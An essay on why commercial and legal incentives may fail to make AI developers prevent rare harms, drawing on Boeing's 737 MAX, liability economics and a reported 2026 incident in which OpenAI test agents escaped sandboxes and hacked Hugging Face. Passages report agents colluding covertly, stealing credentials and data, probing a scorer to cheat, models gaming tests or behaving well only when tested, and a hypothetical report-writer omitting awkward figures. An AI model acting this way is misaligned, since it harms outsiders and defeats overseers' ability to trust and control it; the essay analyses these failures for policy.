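A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gave two examples of flaws in ordinary software that went unnoticed for years. Heartbleed, in an encryption program that much of the internet relied on, lasted about two years, and Log4Shell, in a widely used program for recording what software does, lasted about seven. Heartbleed affected Amazon's cloud service and the payment company Stripe, both of which had a lot to lose. Another commenter pointed out that only one or two people maintained the encryption program. Any large company that used it could have paid for a thorough inspection, but all the other users would have shared the benefit.

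### Customers' losses and developers' data

If a developer's customers run a billion tasks each year, a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would happen about a thousand times. If each customer runs 10,000 of those tasks, there are 100,000 customers, and 99% of them will not see the failure in a given year. The rest will probably treat it as a freak accident.

Suppose each failure costs the customer $100,000. Together, the customers lose $100 million a year, but each expects to lose only $1,000. A customer would therefore spend very little to guard against this failure, even though it bears the whole loss. The developer could fix the fault once for everybody, but its contracts protect it from most of the cost.

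The developer may not notice the thousand failures either. Its records might show that an agent sent a parcel to an address in Leeds, but not that the buyer lives in Bristol. The customer finds that out when the buyer complains. Nobody can see that the mistakes have a common cause unless customers report them and the developer connects the reports.

A very large customer is better able to notice a rare failure. A bank that ran 100 million tasks a year would encounter the same failure about 100 times, often enough to notice a pattern and demand a fix.

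### Systems that behave differently in tests

Hanson expects ordinary testing to reveal problems with alignment. But in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he writes that even a well-tested system could turn against its owners' goals during a sudden jump in power, though he considers such a jump very unlikely. The owners might fail to stop the system because the change happened too fast or because it had been hiding its intentions.

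However, a system could hide its intentions even if it gained power gradually. One commenter on the essay doubted that a system planning to take control would misbehave in ways that reduced the company's revenue before it had succeeded. If that is right, the company could watch its sales and complaints closely and see nothing wrong.

A system can also pass tests it should fail without any plan to deceive. The Claude model that returned the expected answers to programmers' tests had learned to do so because training rewarded it. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers may fail to detect dangerous abilities before release.

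If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, many clean tests can still give false confidence. If it recognises 90% of tests, only 30,000 of 300,000 clean tests provide evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and these rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, running more provides no further evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Customers may also be satisfied with work that only looks good. Suppose a company uses an AI system to prepare monthly reports for its board. The board finds them clear and reassuring, and the auditors find no errors. If the system achieves this partly by leaving out awkward figures, the company won't know to complain and will probably renew the contract. The developer could then earn more by making the reports more convincing than by making them more accurate.

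Big technology companies will no doubt try hard to solve this problem, because they have so much money at stake in systems that do what they want. But they may not succeed, and a company whose customers are already happy has less commercial reason to keep trying.

### What monitoring and shared reports can add

Monitoring catches some failures that tests miss, because it covers the real tasks, including those nobody thought to test. It can also catch a model that behaves well only in tests, provided someone can recognise the bad behaviour when it happens.

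Customers could find rare failures sooner by pooling their reports. If 1,000 customers each ran 10,000 tasks a year and shared every failure, they would see a one-in-a-million failure about ten times a year, while a single customer would see it about once a century on average. Even if they reported only one failure in ten, they would still get about one report a year. After the first report, the other 999 customers could take precautions against the same failure.

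But a company may keep quiet about a failure that would embarrass it or invite lawsuits. Shared reports also can't include failures nobody noticed, such as the figures missing from the board's reports. And somebody has to suffer the first failure before anyone can report it, which is acceptable for a lost parcel but not for a disaster.

### Managers' incentives and unwelcome knowledge

The firm loses money when its product fails, but the manager who approved the release may not. Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost the firm $50 million. Over 20 years the firm expects to lose $20 million, so it should pay $3 million for tests that would find the fault and allow a cheap repair. But the tests would delay the release and cost the manager a $200,000 bonus. She expects to change jobs in three years, and the chance of a failure before then is only about 6%. Even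 if a failure would cost her $1 million in earnings, her expected loss is about $60,000, so she is better off releasing the product on time.

The firm could delay her bonus, or take it back if the product fails, but it can hardly make her wait 20 years.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that sociologists have found that managers often resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. He quotes John Downer, who writes that managers stay in their posts for only a few years and companies must satisfy investors every quarter. Downer concludes that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

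Managers may also misjudge the risk. Trout describes evidence that people either treat a very small chance as zero or greatly exaggerate it. Optimistic people may know the average risk and still believe their own is lower. Most of this research concerns consumers, but Trout cites studies that found similar biases in managers. He adds that older firms in industries that have already seen a catastrophe tend to manage such risks better. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in concluding that firms handle rare risks badly on their own.

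AI companies may also fail to guard against dangers that their staff don't expect. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* said that developers had no automatic way to stop a dangerous training run, and doubted that they would build one, because most of their staff didn't expect sudden jumps in ability.

The law can give a company a reason not to look for a fault, because courts may order much higher damages if the company knew about a danger and ignored it. Suppose a company suspects a fault that, if it exists, would lead to $1 million in claims and cost $2 million to fix. If the company never investigates, it expects to pay at most $1 million. If a test confirms the fault, the company must either spend the $2 million or leave the fault in place and risk another $5 million in damages because an internal email proves that it knew. On these figures, the company is better off not testing.

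Ignorance is a weaker defence under negligence law, because a court can ask what the company should have known and hold it liable for skipping an obvious test. But lawyers may find it harder to prove that a company should have run a test than to produce an email in which an engineer describes the fault. It is hard to tell how often companies avoid learning about faults for this reason, since those that succeed leave little evidence.

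### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a sensor gave false readings to a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

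Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The program relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had obtained permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave it out of their manual.

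The most detailed account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using Boeing's internal records and interviews with its managers.

Boeing had strong evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a flight simulator. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing said it didn't have to share the documents with the FAA.

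Some employees also asked the right questions. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether MCAS activating repeatedly was a safety problem. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could struggle against MCAS and end up with the plane badly out of balance, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

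Boeing also left out important checks. In March 2016 it changed MCAS so the program could move the plane's stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, further at low speeds, but it didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing did not test in a simulator how pilots would cope with a combination of failures that set off MCAS. It also never analysed the loss of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, because it considered this extremely improbable.

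Boeing's danger rating made these omissions easier. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis of the failure.

In 2012, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from the plane's regression testing, which checks that changes haven't broken anything that used to work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure presents this as a sign of pressure to save money, but does not show that the cut testing would have revealed the problem with MCAS.

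Michael Teal, the chief engineer who approved the 2016 change, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He hadn't known about the ten-second test either. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Boeing had all this information, but it hadn't reached the person making the decision.

#### What Boeing stood to lose

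Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean a "greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

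Boeing also rewarded people for meeting these goals. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, it gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. The same year, it gave an award to the team of pilots who had helped develop training without a simulator.

The crashes cost Boeing much more than the Southwest discount. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The settlement included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and heirs, and a $243.6 million penalty, according to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*. Regulators had also grounded the MAX for 20 months. Cancelled orders and planes that Boeing couldn't deliver cost it billions more, according to Fortune (2021).

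Boeing made a second deal with the Justice Department in May 2025, worth more than $1.1 billion (Richer, 2025, *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department*). The deal included another $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality work, according to Air Data News. A judge dismissed the criminal case that November (Fortune, 2025).

The two deals add up to about $3.6 billion, roughly nine times the largest discount Boeing would have owed Southwest. On these figures alone, accepting simulator training would have paid off only if it cut the chance of such a disaster by at least 11 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $20 billion including lost sales, a cut of 2 points would have been enough. But few people at Boeing can have thought that a new airliner had even a 2% chance of a design fault this serious, while the discount was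 written into a contract.

Repeating the failure analysis in 2016 would probably have cost far less than $400 million, so it would have been worth doing even at a much lower risk. But a bad result might have led the FAA to demand simulator training, which could have been very expensive for Boeing and especially unwelcome to employees whose goal was to avoid it.

Boeing shared the blame for the Lion Air crash with others. The Indonesian investigators said that MCAS had been designed and approved without adequate consideration of the likelihood of losing control. They also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that had supplied a part, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds that the replacement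 sensor was badly calibrated. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's approval had complied with regulations.

Despite the crashes, the fear of such costs may still make manufacturers more careful. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, and nobody can count the accidents that this fear led Boeing to prevent.

#### Warnings before the second crash

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same problem on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned how the previous crew had handled the problem.

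After that crash, Boeing could no longer treat an MCAS failure as a remote possibility. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019, Boeing recommended that the FAA require only the lightest level of MCAS training, in which pilots read printed material. The FAA replied on 1 March that this might not be enough. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed nine days later.

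## What happens when the harm falls on outsiders?

Airlines that lost confidence in the 737 MAX could cancel their orders. Outsiders harmed by an AI system can't put that pressure on its developer because they aren't its customers, so the developer loses money from the harm only through lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it gave them a set of exercises called ExploitGym and switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no internet access.

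According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of the exercises were impossible. Agents stuck on these exercises found a way onto the internet and looked for help there.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have been unable to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. The scorer had no such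 check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and took keys to its cloud accounts and internal messaging system, according to OpenAI's technical report. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report, adds that they reached five customer datasets. They also took over someone else's program on Modal, a cloud company. They got in partly by using 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in a public dataset. Those users were careless, but they couldn't have known about OpenAI's tests.

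Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI happened to be a customer, and the next day it asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own involvement on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers handling that failure didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, much as Boeing's chief engineer didn't know about the ten-second simulator test.

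OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. It used this on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during these exercises.

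The models OpenAI sold were therefore better protected than the ones it was testing, as one would expect of a company that worries most about its customers. Part of the difference has a more innocent explanation, because some safeguards would have hidden how well the models could hack. But reading a model's reasoning doesn't make it worse at hacking, so this can't explain why OpenAI left the monitoring off.

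### Who paid for the break-in

PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observes that in such cases the company that was hacked pays for the cleanup. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. In late July, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. OpenAI's August summary of its response mentions no compensation.

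Delangue wanted developers and researchers to use the computing power to build new security tools, as TechSpot explained. He was not trying to recover his company's losses, and he chose not to sue. He said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI also faced some consequences. It paused some of its training and used 3 million hours of processing time to investigate. Three experts estimated for Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that this time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, though Forlini notes that some of this may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether they could trust it.

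OpenAI then changed how it tests. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. Fortune (2026) reported that the new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, though OpenAI said they were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

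A developer can therefore have reason to take more care even if its victim gets nothing. But Hugging Face is a well-known company with a security team that noticed the attack and told the public. If the agents had broken into a small firm that never noticed, OpenAI might have faced much less pressure to change.

Later, in September, a public interest law group asked a court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI called the case without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The claims, which no court has yet tested, include access to government databases that held sensitive health information and at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents (The Vanguard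 USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI and $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, far less than OpenAI spent on its investigation. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of consumers OpenAI misled, but it would have to find 40,000 violations for the penalty to reach $100 million. The injunction could cost OpenAI more than the penalty if it restricted the company's tests.

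According to SGGP, the complaint also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. If so, the company could have suffered bad publicity for at most about a third of them.

### Tests that harm outsiders

Testing can itself cause harm, whereas in the earlier worked example it cost the company money and only reduced harm. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of a model that no customer had used. After the attack, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that these also happened during tests, which Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

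METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from test environments, faked results or acted against their users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many may have harmed nobody outside the company involved.

A developer may choose the cheaper way to run a dangerous test because other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a hacking test costs $1 million with ordinary containment and $3 million with strict containment. Ordinary containment leaves a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million, and strict containment removes that risk. If the developer expects to pay only a fifth of any loss, strict containment would spare it $1 million in expected losses but cost it an extra $2 million. It would therefore choose ordinary containment,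 even though strict containment would leave the developer and outsiders $3 million better off in total.

Skipping the test might be even worse, because the developer could then release a model without knowing how well it can hack. But when a company says it has doubled its testing, outsiders also need to know how it keeps the tests contained.

### Harm that the customer profits from

The break-in didn't benefit any of OpenAI's customers, but other AI failures make money for the customer, who then has no reason to complain. For example, if an AI system writes a shop an advertisement that exaggerates a product's battery life, the shop may sell more, and a competitor with an honest advertisement may lose the sale.

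El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied whether training AI models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. In each round, 20 simulated people read two versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

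They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for dishonest or harmful content, and people checked a sample of its judgements. The table gives some of the results for the second training method. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
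|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content generally became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming more popular while containing less disinformation.

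El and Zou's summary oversimplifies the trade-off in sales by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, because the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, while the one that increased deceptive marketing by 14% increased sales by 5.9%.

These figures still suggest that sellers can't be relied on to police themselves. Based on the sales row of the table, a shop that entered 1,000 such contests would win about 59 more sales and publish about three more misleading pitches. At $20 a sale, it would gain nearly $1,200. The expected penalty for each extra misleading pitch would have to be about $370 to cancel that gain. The shop could perhaps keep most of the extra sales by finding and rewriting the three misleading pitches, but it has little reason to pay for that work if nobody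 punishes it for publishing them.

The simulated shoppers never received the products, so they couldn't return them or warn other people. Real shoppers can, which would probably make some lies unprofitable. Voters and social media readers have less power to punish a false message, because they may never discover that it was false. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

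### How an outsider can get paid

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. It said Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of search results, had included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts after reading this, and it claimed at least $110 million in damages. Google answered that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it had fixed this one quickly.

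An American business that isn't a public figure can generally win such a case by proving that the statement was false, that the publisher was negligent and that the statement caused a loss. Wolf River had unusually good evidence. It could find the false statement by searching for its own name, and customers told it why they were leaving. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system would seldom have either kind of evidence.

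Authors have had more success. In July 2026 a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had copied without permission. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the court considered it lawful to train AI models on books, but not to keep a library of pirated copies.

American copyright law makes these claims unusually easy to bring. Many authors can sue together, and a court can award damages within a set range for each registered work, so authors needn't prove how much money they lost to the copying, whereas a hacked company usually has to prove its losses. Anthropic was also paying for something its staff had done, not for an AI system's misbehavior. But the settlement shows that outsiders can make a developer pay a great deal when the law gives them a simple claim.

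### Trials, taxes and permission to release

Sometimes nobody knows how much harm an AI product will do until people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses a developer that can sell its product to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm.

Customers pay less for a product they expect to harm them, but harm to other people doesn't lower the price. The developer in the model suffers from that harm only as one member of society among many, and also expects it to be milder than everyone else does. So the developer sometimes launches without a trial when a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would run one.

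Suppose a product is worth $100 a year to each user, and most people think the harm to others is equally likely to be $20 or $220 a year per user. The average is $120, so selling it to everyone now would, on average, do more harm than good. A small trial makes sense because it might show that the harm is only $20. But the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the harm is $20, which gives an average of $40. It would therefore expect to profit from an immediate launch even if it had to pay for all the harm.

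Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax. If the government charges for the actual harm after it occurs, the developer expects to pay $40 per user and keep $60, so it launches to everyone. The tax fails here because the developer doesn't expect to pay much.

The government could instead tax the developer $120 per user at the start, based on the government's own estimate, and change the tax after a trial. The developer would lose money by launching to everyone, so it would run a trial, but it might include too many people. It believes the chance of good news is 90%, while everyone else believes it is 50%, so it values the trial's result more highly and will expose more people to get it. The government could adjust the tax for this if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer has no reason to tell the truth.

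Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator itself decide whether to approve the product or first require a trial of a certain size. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. In their model this gives the best possible outcome, because the regulator no longer needs to know what the developer believes. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have done something similar. Some governments have also limited self-driving cars to certain areas while learning how safe the cars are.

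The recommendation depends on the regulator having a good estimate. If the developer in the example is right about the 90%, launching immediately would be worth $60 per user on average, and the compulsory trial would delay that benefit. A developer may be optimistic because it wants to sell its product, but it may also know more than the regulator.

The model also assumes that harm stops when the developer withdraws the product and that a product with fewer users causes less harm. Neither assumption fits the Hugging Face attack. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that drove it, and shutting down the agent does not undo the theft of a dataset. A rule about releases would have come too late to prevent the attack.

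### Prices and agents that waste computing power

Markets might restrain misbehaving agents to some extent even without taxes or regulators, because an agent that wastes computing power costs its owner money. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) develops this idea in a model of a whole economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives his own views.

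Each firm in the model gives computing power to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and something the firm never asked for, such as getting a good score on a test without solving the problem. The agent pursues both the firm's profit and the score. If agents divert more computing power, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Diverting more computing power would then reduce profit by a larger amount, which limits how much the agents divert.

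Pinter then adds a risk that all the firms share. The more computing power agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common disaster is to destroy part of what everyone produces. The disaster would reduce the firms' profits but not the agents' scores.

Suppose another hour of useful work would earn a firm $10, while the agent values the score it could get in that hour at $9, so it does the useful work. If there is a 30% chance of a disaster that would halve the firm's income, the hour is worth only $8.50 on average, and the agent pursues the score instead. This makes a disaster slightly more likely, which makes useful work slightly less attractive to every other agent. In some versions of the model, the same economy can therefore end up either with agents diverting little time to scores and high profits, or with agents diverting a lot of time and low profits.

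No single firm has much effect on this shared risk, so each ignores its own contribution when deciding how much AI to buy. As a result, firms in Pinter's basic model can buy too much AI. In his version with two industries, firms in one industry may buy too little, and a small charge on computing power can help or hurt depending on which industry pays it.

The firms can also pay to check their agents' work, but this does not necessarily make people better off. If every firm checks more, the agents do more useful work, firms want more workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which cancels some of the improvement, and the firms still have to pay for the checks. Pinter finds that people can gain if all the firms together move a little money from buying AI to checking it. This reduces diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful production.

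Pinter asked AI models for plausible inputs to his model. Their central estimates produce little diversion, and the shared risk increases it only slightly, but their worse scenarios produce much larger losses. Nobody has measured how strongly an AI agent values a test score compared with its owner's profit, so these results aren't evidence that the real risk is small.

Prices also restrain an agent only if it cares about profit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nothing they did earned OpenAI any money. In Pinter's terms, they cared only about the score, so a change in wages or prices would not have changed their behavior.

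### Reporting and audit laws

Some governments now require checks that a developer might otherwise skip. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, which is a much stronger reason to spend money on testing than California's $2,500 per violation. The Act's testing duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, don't start until December 2027.

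The Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a research model it never sells.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to send summaries of their assessments of internally used models to the state. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

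This law may not require a developer to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

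Reports can reach a regulator even when the victim hasn't noticed the harm, so they could make it harder for a developer to avoid paying for a hidden failure. But a duty to report, like the higher damages for known faults, may discourage a developer from looking for faults.

Audits could help with this problem, and an Illinois law, SB 315, provides for them. An auditor can ask what a developer monitors as well as what it has found. OpenAI had good monitoring software but left it off during its most dangerous tests, and an auditor with a list of those tests might well have noticed.

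An auditor also needs to be independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove private information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether a harsh report would discourage AI companies from inviting investigators again. An auditor whose access was guaranteed by law would have less reason to worry about that.

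## What happens when the loss is larger than the firm can pay?

OpenAI could have paid for all the damage its agents did to Hugging Face if a court had ordered it to. But an AI system might cause a loss that no developer could cover, for example by disabling a country's power grid or helping someone release a dangerous virus. For a sense of scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

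Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages for a harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm may take too little care even if the courts always find it liable, because it ignores the part of the loss it can't pay.

In Shavell's model, a firm with assets of y that could cause a larger loss, L, makes roughly the same choice as a firm in the earlier worked example that bears a share s = y/L of the loss. For example, a firm that could pay only a fifth of the loss behaves as if it bore a fifth of it.

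### A safeguard against a $100 billion loss

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss from $200 million to $100 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it declines.

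The developer may also run a system that should not run at all. If the system earned it $400 million a year and benefited nobody else, the developer would keep it running, because it expects to bear only $200 million of the $1 billion in total losses expected each year. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

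A negligence rule can give the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability. If courts accept the safeguard as adequate care, a developer that buys it owes nothing after a disaster. The safeguard would then save the developer its whole $200 million expected loss, rather than half of it as under strict liability. That is still less than the safeguard's $300 million cost, but a developer with more than $30 billion to lose would buy it, whereas under strict liability the threshold is $60 billion.

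Shavell reached the same ranking in a model where care takes effort but doesn't use up the money available to pay victims. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money. The ranking therefore depends on the model's assumptions, though negligence does better in this example.

### Rising valuations and extinction

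As AI companies become more valuable, their owners have more to lose. Under strict liability, a developer worth $60 billion would break even on the safeguard, and one worth $100 billion or more would buy it because it would save the full $500 million. But a developer worth $1 trillion would bear only a sixteenth of a $16 trillion loss. That is a smaller share than the tenth borne by the company in the earlier worked example, which did no testing.

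A high valuation does more to encourage care than to compensate victims. Shares are valuable because investors expect future profits, and a disaster could destroy most of those profits before anyone collected damages. The owners would lose that value, so they have reason to prevent the disaster, but the victims might receive little of it. The incentive also weakens if the valuation falls, because a developer that is running out of money has little left to lose and may risk a rushed release.

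If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay it. To a developer that thought only about money, human extinction would be no worse than bankruptcy. But the people who run the company would also die, which gives them a strong reason to avoid the risk if they believe in it. Overconfidence may therefore be a bigger danger than indifference. A developer that wrongly believes its system could never kill everyone might still respond to penalties for smaller accidents that it does expect.

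### Oil producers in Texas

If judgment-proof firms take too little care, they should become more careful once they can no longer leave others to pay for the damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) tested this with oil and gas producers in Texas. An old well can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it, but plugging costs money and earns nothing. Many producers were tiny, and a fifth had revenue below about $27,000 a year. A firm that size could pump a well until it was nearly dry and then go out of business, leaving the state with an unplugged well, which regulators call an orphan well.

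In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. A firm could deposit money with the state or pay an insurer to promise to cover environmental costs if the firm went out of business. Insurers charge more to firms with weak finances or poor safety records.

Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, so it was close to random. This made it possible to separate the effect of the bonds from other changes in the industry, according to *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), an earlier version of the research.

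The table gives the share of producers that left the industry in each year, starting in March. The figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Size of producer | 2001, before the bonds | 2002, as the bonds took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
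| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

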